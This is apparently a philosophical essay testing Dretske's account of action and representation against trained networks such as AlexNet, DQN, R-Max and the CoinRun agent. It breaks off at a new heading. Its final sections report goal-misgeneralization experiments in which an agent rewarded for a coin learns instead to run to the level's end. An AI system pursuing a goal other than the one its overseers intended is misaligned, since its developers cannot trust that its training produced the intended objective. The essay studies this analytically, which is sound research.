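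Dretske had avoided this conflict by having reasons explain the connection between the state in the man's brain and the movement of his legs. But as Ludwig points out, physiology can also explain the connection. A full account of how a shock strengthens a connection in the sea slug would include electrical activity and chemical signals but not what anything means. If a similar account of how the man's brain developed is complete, his reasons seem to have nothing left to explain.

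Ludwig answers that explanations compete only if they are independent. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer doesn't sink through it, and so do electrostatic forces at the surfaces of the two objects. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure accounts for both its solidity and the forces. Ludwig concludes that reasons must likewise depend on physiology in some systematic way, and that Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause can't give reasons and physiology separate things to explain.

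This answer works rather well for the rat. The fact that the rat's brain state indicated the lamp consists of ordinary physical facts about the lamp, the rat's eye and the nerves behind it. A physiologist looking only inside the skull could report that the state was active each time food arrived, but to explain why this kept happening she would have to mention the lamp and the wiring of the box. Lockery and Stich similarly observe that tracing every step from stimulus to movement will not explain why one rat presses when the light goes on and its identical twin does not. For that we need each rat's history and past environment.

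Kim could reply that lamps and switches are physical too, so a wider physical account would still contain nothing mental. Dretske would have agreed, since he wanted to build meaning out of physical relations like indication. But he would then have to give up the idea that reasons explain something a complete physical science would not. He seems to have accepted this by 1991, when he agreed that his account should mainly address the dependence of content on things outside the head.

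Kim's objection therefore doesn't affect the theory of action, which requires only that learning took place partly because of a correlation, however physical the correlation may be. It takes away one of the original arguments for the theory of how content causes, but does not show that what an internal state indicates makes no difference. (Other critics accept that behavior has structuring causes but deny that these are facts about meaning, which depends on exactly what a learned state represents.)

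Ludwig also thinks that Dretske's definition of representation makes explanations by reasons nonsensical. On that definition, a state represents beer in the fridge if it causes some movement *because* it indicated beer in the fridge. If we substitute this for "represents" when we explain the movement, the explanation becomes that the state causes the movement because it causes some movement because it indicated beer. This explains a connection by the fact that the connection has an explanation, but Ludwig says that having an explanation isn't what brings something about. If Dretske instead defined representation as merely having indicated something in the past, almost everything would represent something, since anything that lasts for a while will have indicated something.

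When Dretske commented on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper at a meeting in 1991, he replied that a belief's content points to the earlier facts that did the causing. The sunburn example supports him here too. "It's red because it's sunburn" means roughly that the skin is red because it is red because of the sun, which sounds like nonsense but is still a good explanation. On this reply, though, the content of the man's belief shows what kind of cause to look for but is not itself that cause. This counts against the theory of how content causes, if that theory says that content itself is causally relevant. The theory of action does not need content to be causally relevant, because it refers directly to the earlier indicating.

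### Indicating a house or resembling it

Some philosophers object that the correlations on which Dretske bases his account, between the world and a creature's internal states, can't explain what the creature is disposed to do. They say that resemblance can. The shape of a thermostat's strip varies with temperature in an orderly way, so a pattern in the strip resembles a pattern in the room. According to these critics, this resemblance enables the thermostat to control the furnace. The thermostat would still work if the strip's shape matched the temperature without being caused by it, but not if the room warmed and cooled a strip that kept its shape.

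Neither comparison separates resemblance from indication as Dretske defined it, because in both the thermostat works when the state that controls the circuit indicates the temperature and fails when it does not. Indication requires a reliable correlation but no particular causal relation, so a strip whose shape always matched the temperature, for whatever reason, would indicate it. If a strip warms without bending, its temperature indicates the room's, but its shape, which opens and closes the circuit, does not.

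The critics are right that the orderly pattern matters. If a strip had only two shapes, one for cold and one for warm, nobody could use it to hold a room at any temperature they chose. But resemblance doesn't show how a state's relation to the world could affect what a person does at the moment of action. If someone had rearranged the man's kitchen while he was out, his memory of the layout would no longer resemble it. He would still walk straight to where the fridge used to be, because his legs respond to what is in his brain. So resemblance, like indication, can explain why a state came to control movement, but it doesn't cause the man's movements that night.

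Both of Dretske's theories survive the objection, but they need an addition to explain new acts. A single indicator of beer in the fridge can at most take the man there by the route he has learned. If he instead has something like a map, with parts that correspond to the rooms and the ways between them, he can find his way when the usual door is locked, by a route he has never taken and so has never been rewarded for taking. Dretske liked Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which we steer, but his theory uses only the idea that beliefs steer. Explaining new acts seems to require that beliefs also resemble maps in having parts that a person can combine in new ways.

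## The image classifier and the Atari player: which trained networks act

Nobody can reconstruct exactly how a man learned to look for drinks in refrigerators, so it is hard to check whether his memories came to control his movements because they were accurate. Artificial neural networks are easier to study because engineers know the strengths of a network's connections before training and can record every change that training makes. If Dretske's account of action is right, they should be able to find out whether a particular network acts.

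Dretske doubted that any machine acts, both in *Machines and the mental* (1985) and in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), where he held that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. He seems to have worried that machines are like a thermostat, whose wiring reflects its builder's beliefs and not any thoughts of its own.

The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* reproduce a passage in which Dretske explains what building a mind would take. He thought you understand a thing only if you know how to build it from parts that don't already have the feature you are trying to produce. A recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, and a recipe for thought can't list thoughts. Using other people's thoughts doesn't help, because that would be like making "one person's candy out of another person's candy." The thermostat doesn't meet this condition because the engineer's belief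 about the strip is one of the ingredients.

Dretske added that some recipes work only for a particular cook. Nobody can make a Rembrandt in the basement, however closely the result resembles one. If thoughts are like this, nobody could produce them by copying the wiring of a brain that has them. But an engineer who builds a network with arbitrary connections and then lets it learn isn't copying anything, and the learning really happens to that network. *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in networks of this kind, so Dretske may have meant in 1993 only that nobody can install intelligence ready-made. On that reading the two remarks are consistent, and the later one is little obstacle to people who build learning machines.

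*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published with Dretske's 1993 paper, gives the builder a larger role. It distinguishes a system acquiring a state that represents something from a state coming to represent something. A builder can install a state in advance and arrange it so that the machine's ordinary experience is "destined" to make it represent a particular thing. The sea slug is a natural example, since its siphon neurons were already connected to its gill before any pinch strengthened the connection. This seems right, and it is consistent with Dretske's requirement, because experience still has to turn the state into a representation.

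Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, draw a similar line between kinds of machine. They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between dispositions such as fragility, which a vase has simply because of what it is made of, and abilities such as playing chess, which take practice and feedback to acquire. They argue that programs that follow rules of logic have only dispositions like the vase's, while machines that learn from rewards can have abilities. Dretske's doubts fit the rule-following programs well. But machines can learn from feedback in different ways, and the differences matter a great deal.

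### A classifier that meets the conditions

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with the right answers. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where an unknown function f produced each y from its x, and the system has to find a function h that approximates f. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues described in 2012, learned to classify pictures this way. Each x was a picture and each y was one of 1,000 labels. Given a picture, AlexNet assigned a probability to every label. The training procedure then compared these probabilities with the correct label, calculated how much each connection had contributed to the error (backpropagation), and adjusted each connection slightly to reduce that error (gradient descent).

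A version with only two labels, panda and teapot, shows what this does. Suppose the network has an internal pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas and not with pictures of teapots. Two connections lead from this pattern, one to each label, and both have a weight of 0. The probability of a label is e raised to the power of its weight, divided by the sum of that quantity for both labels, so at first each label gets 0.5. After each picture, the weight for each label changes by

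0.5 × (target − probability),

where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. The first panda raises the panda weight to 0.25 and lowers the teapot weight to −0.25, which brings the probability of "panda" to 0.62. A second panda brings it to 0.71. If the pattern had occurred equally often with teapots, the corrections would have pulled in opposite directions, and neither label would have gained a lasting advantage.

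Butlin argues that AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions. It has internal patterns that correlate with features of its input, it learns to produce certain outputs when those patterns occur, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything, and few people would call it an agent. It can perform its function well or badly, but so can a heart, which isn't an agent. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

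Dretske could try to apply his rule about ingredients to AlexNet, because other people's thoughts went into its training. Somebody labeled each panda picture as a panda because they believed it showed one. If the labelers had consistently called red pandas foxes, AlexNet would have learned to do the same. But the labelers had no beliefs about AlexNet's internal patterns. In this respect they resemble the experimenter who wired the Skinner box and left the rat's brain to form its own connections. Training can also work without labelers. A network that learns to predict tomorrow's rain from today's satellite picture could get its corrections from a rain gauge, and it seems no more of an agent than AlexNet.

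Dretske has a better defense if he adds the condition that would exclude the dog's salivating, that the consequences of an output must help to explain why the system learned to produce it. This would also exclude AlexNet. The correct label for a picture is the same whatever probabilities the network assigns, so the network doesn't learn from what its outputs bring about. Whether the added condition is enough depends on what we should say about a network that does learn from consequences.

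### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than correct answers. The standard example from the same period is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. It reached human-level performance on Atari video games. As Butlin describes it, DQN received the game's score and the pixels a human player would see on the screen, and its outputs were joystick moves. It trained separately on each game and lost its ability to play one when trained on another.

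Researchers in this field call the input at each moment a state and the output an action, whether or not it is an action in the philosopher's sense. After each output, the system receives a new state and a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The new state depends on the previous state, the output and, usually, chance. The system's task is to learn a policy that brings as much total reward as possible.

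The difficulty is that a good move may earn no reward when the system makes it. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, illustrates this with coffee. Drinking a cup may be worthwhile in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking. DQN estimates this kind of value as Q(s, a), the total reward that the system can expect after taking action a in state s, given how it will choose later.

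DQN doesn't have to wait until the end of a game to correct an estimate. Haas explains the method, known as temporal-difference learning, with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 percent, and on Tuesday she puts it at 60. She could wait for Saturday and then revise her Monday method. But she can also lower Monday's figure on Tuesday, because the later forecast is probably better informed. Q-learning does the same with rewards. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule is

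new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 0.5 × [R + 0.9 × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The 0.9 is a discount factor, which makes a later reward count for slightly less than an immediate one.

Suppose a game starts in a room, s1, where the system has two possible actions. It can pick up a coin (a3), which gives a reward of 2 and ends the game, or go through a door (a2), which gives no reward and leads to a second room, s2. There it can open a chest (a4), which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0.

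| | Door in s1 (a2) | Chest in s2 (a4) | Coin in s1 (a3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one try of each route | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| After two tries of each route | 2.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| After three tries of each route | 4.5 | 8.75 | 1.75 |

On the first trip through the door, the system earns no points and enters a room where its estimated future reward is 0, so the door's value stays at 0. Opening the chest then raises that action's value to 5. On the second trip, the room's estimated future reward is 5, so the door's value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The coin's value is only 1.5, so the system now favors the door, even though going through it has never itself earned a point. With more tries, the door's value approaches 9 and the coin's approaches 2.

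In the walk to the refrigerator, the same mechanism passed a little weight back from the drink to standing up, but here the system has a choice. After one try of each route, the coin has the higher value. If the system always took the action with the highest value, it would then take the coin forever, so it has to try the door now and then even though the door looks worse. The result also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the door's value would approach 1, and the system would settle on the coin.

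DQN's games had far too many possible screens for a table like this, so DQN estimated Q from the pixels with a neural network. The training procedure used the difference between the old estimate and the improved one to adjust the network's connections.

Animals may learn in a similar way. Haas reports that researchers in the 1990s found that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than an animal expected. This doesn't show that DQN acts, but it is hard to exclude a machine that may learn as rats do from an account of action that Dretske developed for rats.

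### The instrumental view

Butlin proposes that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't, because only DQN learns to produce outputs for what they lead to. On what he calls the instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives certain outputs in response to certain inputs, and it does so because of a process that involves learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

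AlexNet fails the second condition because its outputs do not affect which picture comes next. Even if they did, the effect would play no part in gradient descent on labels, since each correction depends only on the current picture and its label. DQN's outputs change the screen, and its learning rule uses those changes.

Butlin tests the view on other machines, including systems that solve bandit problems, which are named after the slot machine. Such a system has several levers, each of which gives random rewards around some average. It learns from these rewards which lever is best, and its goal is to get the highest total reward. Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next.

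Some bandit systems are harder to dismiss. Suppose one lever always pays 50 cents, and an untried lever has a 40 percent chance of always paying a dollar and a 60 percent chance of never paying. For a single pull the known lever is better, since the untried one pays 40 cents on average. But a system with ten pulls left does better to try the unknown lever first. One pull shows which kind of lever it is, so the system can use the better lever from then on and expect $6.70 in total, compared with $5 if it never tries. A system that makes this pull to learn from it seems to be choosing an output for its contribution to later reward, although the levers themselves don't change. Butlin's "generally" leaves room for such cases. His verdict does fit simple bandit programs, which keep a running average for each lever and occasionally pull one at random, because they don't choose pulls this way.

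Bandit problems also raise a difficulty for the rat example. In the four trials with a light and a tone, food came immediately after a press or not at all, and pressing didn't affect whether the light or the tone came next. A program that learned only by that rule would be solving a bandit problem with a cue added, so on the instrumental view it wouldn't be acting. Yet its presses would have the history Dretske asked for, and their consequences would help explain why it pressed.

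We can see which condition to prefer by changing how AlexNet is trained. Suppose its trainers never gave it the correct label, only a 1 if its answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It would then learn from the consequences of its outputs, but it would still be sorting unconnected pictures, and it seems no more of an agent than before. This counts in favor of the instrumental view over the weaker requirement that consequences must matter. If we still want to say that the rat acts, that is probably because real rats do more than the four trials include. A press drops food into a tray, and the rat has to go to the tray and eat. Pressing is worth learning only because of what the rat can do next, so a rat that passes credit back from eating to pressing meets Butlin's second condition.

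A planner is a program that works out the best policy from a model of the environment supplied by its programmer. In the game with two rooms, a planner would compare the door's value, 0.9 × 10 = 9, with the coin's value, 2, and go through the door the first time it played. Its outputs are plainly instrumental, but it has learned nothing, so Butlin says it isn't an agent. He says the same of a robot whose engineers program it to move efficiently through one particular maze.

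The claim that planners that don't learn are not agents is easier to accept for the robot in the maze than for a program that plans its way through situations its programmer never imagined, as chess programs do when they beat the people who wrote them. Butlin excludes planners because they have little autonomy, since their information about the world came from somebody else. He also argues against basing agency on reasoning that takes place just before an output, because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of this and yet the two seem to differ in whether they act. That argument shows that a system can act without such reasoning, but not that a system could reason well about consequences and still fail to act. One could hold that learning for instrumental value and planning for it are two ways to be an agent. The case against planners therefore depends on the general requirement of learning,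 which Butlin took from Dretske without fully defending it.

Monte Carlo control also learns from reward, but its learning rule doesn't refer to which state follows which. The system plays the game many times with a fixed policy, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and averages the results. It then changes its policy to favor the actions with higher averages, and repeats. Suppose the system at first opens the chest only half the times it reaches the second room, and otherwise leaves with nothing. Without discounting, the average after going through the door is 5, and the average after taking the coin is 2. The system now favors the door, and in the second room it favors the chest, so the door's average rises to 10 in the next round of games.

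This procedure doesn't store the fact that the door leads to the chest, but the door's average is higher because the door leads to the chest in the game. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. He requires only that the effects of a system's outputs on its later inputs influence how it learns, not that the system represent those effects. This condition is fairly generous, and it has to be if animals without much foresight are to count as agents.

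Butlin explains why this kind of learning should matter by distinguishing functions from goals. If training keeps a feature of a system because of its effects, that feature has the function of producing those effects. AlexNet's connections have functions. On his account, a goal belongs to a whole system, and the system has it only if its learning responds to how its outputs affect what comes next and makes more reward likely over whole episodes. We can explain why the system in the game goes through the door by saying how doing so contributes to its score. We can't explain why AlexNet labels a picture "panda" in this way, because giving one label doesn't help it get another right. Butlin doesn't claim that a system with a goal in this sense has the goal in mind, as a person might.

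Many systems learn in both ways. Haas describes a program that trained on the board game Go, first by supervised learning from games between people and then by reinforcement learning against itself, and reached superhuman play. On the instrumental view, its moves would have become actions gradually, as self-play came to explain more about why it made them.

### Systems that look ahead

Q-learning and Monte Carlo control are model-free: they estimate how good each action is without learning what it leads to. A model-based system learns how its outputs change the state and uses this to choose. Butlin's example is R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. It keeps one table of which states follow which actions and another of the reward to expect in each state. Before each move, it calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes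 the first action of the best sequence. In the game with two rooms, a system like this that had learned the tables would find the route to the chest if it looked two steps ahead, but would take the coin if it looked only one step ahead.

R-Max meets Dretske's conditions, according to Butlin, and it behaves instrumentally. Unlike the planner, it learned its model from its own experience. It also makes the effects of its outputs more explicit than DQN does, because it carries information forward from actions to their results. DQN uses Q-learning, which passes credit back from rewards to the actions that led to them.

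The difference matters when something changes. Suppose the Q-learning system has tried each route twice, so that the door's value is 2.25 and the coin's is 1.5. Somebody then empties the chest and starts the system in the second room for two games. The chest's value falls from 7.5 to 1.875, but the door's value doesn't change, because the system hasn't used the door. When the system starts in the first room again, it still goes through the door. That trip lowers the door's value to 1.97, which is still higher than the coin's. A second trip lowers it to 1.41, and the system then takes the coin. A model-based system that had corrected its entry for the empty chest would calculate that the door now leads to no reward, and would take the coin immediately.

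The Q-learning system resembles the overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a food it has come to dislike, and the model-based system resembles the briefly trained rat that stops. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that both kinds of system can satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that those that use a model to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This would supply what Dretske's account lacked in the case of the walk to the refrigerator. The system takes the coin because the door leads to the second room and the chest there is empty. It learned these two facts separately and has never been rewarded for acting on both together.

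Recruitment can explain part of this. The table entries have their contents because of what happened in the game, and they influence the system's moves because they record what happened. But the designers supplied the procedure that combines the entries, just as a pocket calculator's designers supplied its circuits. Dretske would have to accept that a system can act for reasons without having learned how to reason. He would probably have to accept this for people too, if some of our ability to combine beliefs is inborn. A tougher critic might say that reasons require more than a search through tables, such as the ability to ask whether the reward is worth having. Few animals would meet that standard, and the briefly trained rat surely wouldn't.

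*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of agency, in living and artificial systems alike. On this view DQN, which has no such model, isn't an agent, and an animal seems not to be one while habit controls its behavior. Butlin's position, which recognizes both a minimal form of agency and a more demanding one, seems preferable because it distinguishes DQN from AlexNet, whereas a theory that recognized only agents with models would put them in the same class.

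### How well DQN fits Dretske's account

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits DQN well. Once DQN has learned a game, the picture on the screen triggers each move, and the history of scores explains why that picture leads to that move and not another. We can vary either cause and hold the other fixed. If the coin had been worth 10 and the chest 2, the system in the two-room game would have learned to take the coin, even though the first room looked the same. If we keep the training the same but start the system in the second room, it opens the chest.

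Reward is the structuring cause only in combination with the states in which it arrived, because ten points with no record of what came before them could not favor any move. During training, the same screen can be both a triggering cause and a structuring cause, as the electrician's movements were. It triggers one move and, through the correction that follows, helps determine what later screens will trigger.

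DQN fits Dretske's account of desire less well. Dretske identified a rat's desire for food with its receptivity to food. In place of that receptivity, DQN has only a learning rule that moves its estimates toward the score, and people wrote the rule and chose the score as the reward. As Haas puts it, reward in machine learning is something the researcher designs to communicate what she wants the system to achieve. It resembles the number somebody sets on a thermostat's dial.

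Animals seem to be in a different position. Haas cites a problem that the researchers Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. No one gives an animal points for what it does. It gets the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace and has to attach a value to these itself. Exactly how it does so is still disputed.

DQN didn't choose its score, but animals don't choose their basic appetites either. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs to be keen to herd, and we still think that the dog is doing the herding. The thermostat's designer decided which state of the strip would control the furnace, whereas DQN's designers decided only what would count as reward, and the network's own play determined which screens would lead to which moves. If DQN has anything like beliefs and desires, its beliefs meet Dretske's standard better than its desires do.

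The fit is also loose in how training changes a network. In the picture of learning that Lockery and Stich drew from Dretske, the animal already has a state that indicates the light, and learning links this state to the paw. Q-learning with a table comes close to this, because each correction changes one entry. DQN instead adjusts connections throughout its network with every correction. Haas notes that systems of this type also learn their own representations, whereas older ones relied on a designer to specify them. The same corrections therefore make an internal pattern a better indicator of, say, a ball's position and give it more control over the joystick.

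Dretske's third condition can still hold if we apply it to one correction at a time. Before training, some pattern may correlate slightly with the ball's position. If so, moves that depend on this pattern will do slightly better than chance, and the next correction will favor it. At each stage, what the pattern already indicates helps to explain how much control it has over the moves at the next stage.

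Shared connections complicate even this explanation. Suppose a move's value on a given screen is the sum of the weights of the units that the screen activates. Screen A activates units 1 and 2, screen B activates units 2 and 3, and all the weights start at 0. The move brings a reward of 1 on screen A, and the weights of units 1 and 2 each rise by 0.2. The move's value on screen A becomes 0.4. Its value on screen B also rises to 0.2, although the system has never seen screen B. This is useful if the two screens show nearly the same position, but harmful if the move is fatal on screen B.

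So when DQN first receives screen B, the structuring cause of its response is what happened on screen A. The tone's state gained some weight in the same way when the tone sounded together with the light, but the rat had only two weights. In DQN, corrections on any screen can alter the response to any other, which is presumably why training on a new game destroyed its skill at an old one. Reward explains how the whole network came to play as it does, but it is much harder to say which internal states the rewards recruited or what those states indicate.

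## The butterfly and the CoinRun agent: what a learned state represents

Even when we know which internal state learning recruited, it can be unclear what the state represents. The rat's state, for example, indicates both that the lamp is on and that the second switch is closed. On Dretske's theory, a state represents the condition whose indication explains why the state controls a movement. If there is no fact about which condition that is, the state has no definite content, and Dretske cannot say which thought governs the movement.

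### The bird that avoids viceroys

Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one quickly learns to avoid monarchs. The viceroy butterfly has evolved to look like the monarch but does not store the substance, and birds that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. Dretske introduced this example, and Lockery and Stich used it to argue against him.

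They imagine a bird that has eaten several foul-tasting monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that had stored no toxins. The bird now avoids any butterfly that puts it into a certain internal state, C. This state correlates with monarchs, but also with the wider class of monarchs and viceroys and the narrower class of foul-tasting monarchs.

Under Dretske's rule, the bird's state seems to represent only the narrow class, because the bird learned only from the foul monarchs. Lockery and Stich reply that the same rule gives an absurd result for a rat whose presses bring food only some of the times the light is on. The rat's state would represent only the flashes that went with food, although nothing in the rat can tell those flashes from the others. They add that this leaves the rat's persistence during the other flashes unexplained. This second objection seems wrong, since a false belief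 could explain the persistence. The bigger problem is the number of false beliefs. If one press in 20 brings food, the rat is mistaken 19 times out of 20, although its eyes are working perfectly.

Suppose instead that C represents everything that triggers it. The bird's state is the same whether it sees a monarch or a viceroy, so C represents both, and a bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake. Lockery and Stich see no way to limit this to monarchs and viceroys. If a painted paper monarch triggered C, C would have to represent it too. C could then never be false, but Dretske introduced functions so that representations could be false.

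Most of us would say that C represents monarchs, foul or not. That reading allows for error and isn't absurdly narrow, but the bird's history doesn't favor it. Suppose the bird bites ten butterflies that trigger C and learns by a rule like the one in the rat's four trials. If the mix of butterflies stays the same for long enough, the strength of the connection between C and avoidance will hover around the share that tasted foul.

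| The ten butterflies | Strength of C's connection to avoidance |
|---|---|
| 7 foul monarchs, 1 harmless monarch, 2 harmless viceroys | about 0.7 |
| 7 foul viceroys, 3 harmless monarchs | about 0.7 |
| 10 harmless monarchs | 0 |
| 10 foul monarchs | close to 1 |

Changing the species doesn't affect whether C is recruited, as long as the butterflies look alike, but changing the taste does. So the correlation with monarchs as such didn't cause C to be recruited.

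Dretske's strict definition of indication makes the problem worse because it requires a probability of 1. In the first row, given C, the probability that a butterfly is a monarch is 0.8 and that it is a foul monarch is 0.7, so C indicates neither. It indicates only that there is a monarch or a viceroy, and on that reading the bird is never wrong about viceroys. Lockery and Stich could consider the narrower readings only because they defined indication more loosely.

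Human beliefs draw much finer distinctions. Lockery and Stich point out that Oedipus believed Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but did not believe that his mother would be. A man can believe that his wife's ring holds a diamond even if he can't tell a diamond from a fake. These examples count heavily against Dretske's theory as an account of human belief, but less heavily against it as an account of bird belief, because there may be no precise answer to what a bird believes about a butterfly.

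### Indication or mere coincidence

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue against the claim that facts about meaning are structuring causes. They first argue that it commits Dretske to deeply counterintuitive, fine-grained distinctions between meanings. Suppose one bird avoids monarch butterflies because they taste foul and another because something on them stings its beak. Different facts then explain how the birds' states came to control avoidance, so it seems the states would have to differ in meaning, even though both birds avoid the same butterflies and we would ordinarily say that both recognize monarchs.

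Hofmann and Schulte then argue that even these finely divided meanings are not the structuring causes. What a state indicated helps make up its meaning, but it is a separate fact and a better candidate for the cause. This argument resembles Ludwig's complaint that the function comes too late. Finally, they argue that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation (that certain conditions were present together) rather than facts about indication.

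Suppose a brain cell fires at random half the time, and by luck it fires on every trial when the rat's light is on and on no others. The chance of this over 20 trials is about one in a million. Learning would connect the cell to the paw just as firmly as it would connect a state that indicates the light, although the cell indicates nothing. Since learning would go the same way without any indication, one might conclude that the coincidences alone explain the connection.

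That conclusion is too strong. A gambler with a loaded die wins because sixes come up, and he would have won the same money if a fair die had happened to give the same throws. The loading still helps to explain his winnings, because it explains why there were so many sixes. In the same way, indication explains why the rat's state kept occurring when the light was on, so it is a cause one step further back. This reply gives a role to indication but not to function, and the theory of how content causes behavior needs more than that. The theory of action is safer, since it requires only that a correlation helped to explain the learning. But we still have to specify what the state was correlated with, and for the bird there are several answers.

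### Choosing among the contents

According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the most popular way to allow for error is to treat it as malfunction, where a structure whose function is to carry information fails to do so. This account fits the rat whose brain an experimenter stimulates in the dark. But nothing has gone wrong inside a bird that avoids a viceroy. We can still say that the bird's state has failed to perform its function only once we have settled what that function is.

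*Teleosemantics*, a chapter in the collection *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, answers this by looking at the response. Some monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. On this view, each call represents the circumstance in which the response would help the monkeys survive. Avoiding a butterfly is appropriate when it is foul, so the bird's state would represent foul food, and both viceroys and harmless monarchs would fool the bird. This agrees with the table, where taste made the difference.

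But it also brings back the problem of the rat that is wrong 19 times out of 20. We could avoid this by saying that the rat's state represents the light as a time when pressing is worth a try, which is true even when a particular press fails. If we treat the bird likewise, its state represents the butterfly as *probably* foul. In the first row of the table, seven in ten butterflies that look like this are foul, so this is true even of a viceroy, and the bird again makes no mistake.

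The problem also arises for inherited responses. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* shows this with neurons that become active when a dragonfly sees a mosquito, which might represent either of the things named in the title. Another reply is that a state can have several contents at once. Collier, defending theories that base content on correlation, argues that when they assign several contents to a state, the contents serve different explanatory aims. Dretske could use this argument because he already separates what sets off a behavior from why the animal learned it. The butterfly's look sets off the avoidance, and the bird learned to avoid such butterflies because they tasted foul. On this view, a bird that avoids a viceroy is right about its look and wrong about its taste.

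This seems the best reply for birds and rats. But it implies that the sentence "the bird believes that…" has no single correct ending, and a similar conclusion is harder to accept for a man who can tell us that he meant beer and not ale.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can separate two conditions that always went together in a network's training and see which one the network follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward.

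Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

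A player that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so researchers need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. Avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the 3.6-point gap. In one level, the trained network jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

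Shah, Varma and colleagues reported an even better control in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They repeated the experiment with ten training runs and tested the networks with an invisible coin. The networks earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so seeing it did little to help them reach it.

### What the network was after

In training, the coin and the end of the level went together as closely as the rat's lamp and switch, so the rewards fit "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. But if a state that indicated the coin had controlled the network's moves, hiding the coin should have changed where the network went, and it did not. On Dretske's account, then, a belief about the coin did not govern its run.

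A belief about the end of the level may not have governed the agent's running either. Running right was rewarded in every level, whatever was on the screen, much as every press brought food for the rat that was fed with the lamp on or off. To that extent, what the network's states indicated doesn't explain why it learned to run right. Its jumps are different, because jumping helps only when there is something to jump over. Presumably, some state that correlates with obstacles came to control jumping for that reason. Dretske's conditions therefore seem to imply that the jumps were actions but the running was not, which is a strange way to divide one continuous run.

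His account of desire as receptivity to what strengthens behavior fits the network badly. The program rewarded the network for touching the coin and would have given it nothing for reaching an end that had no coin. On this definition the network wanted coins, or perhaps points, but when tested it ran past the coins. Training had also finished by then, so nothing the network received could strengthen its behavior, and strictly speaking it no longer wanted anything. Neither conclusion matches the obvious description, that it was trying to get to the right.

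Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that depends on present behavior instead. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act as it does were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't if they were certain to grow without water. When the coin was right in front of the CoinRun network, it carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. They admit that they could not check every combination of outcomes, so the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. The test is a better guide than Dretske's definition to what the network will do next, but it doesn't explain how the network came to be this way.

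The network's parts may not even have had the same goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a network in which one part, the actor, chooses the moves and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and in a comparison of 950 images a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right, leaving the place that the critic rated highest. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to favor being at the wall. If what a system wants is what it values, we should look at the critic, but the critic's preference doesn't match where the network went.

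A maze experiment by the same team points to a factor that Dretske's account leaves out, the learner's own makeup. They rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape had always gone together in training, so the history of rewards can't explain this preference by itself, and something about how the network learns must have favored color. Similarly, the bird's eyes determine which butterflies look alike to it. A learned state's content, if it has a definite one, seems to depend on the learner's makeup as well as on what happened to it.

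### Moving the coin during training

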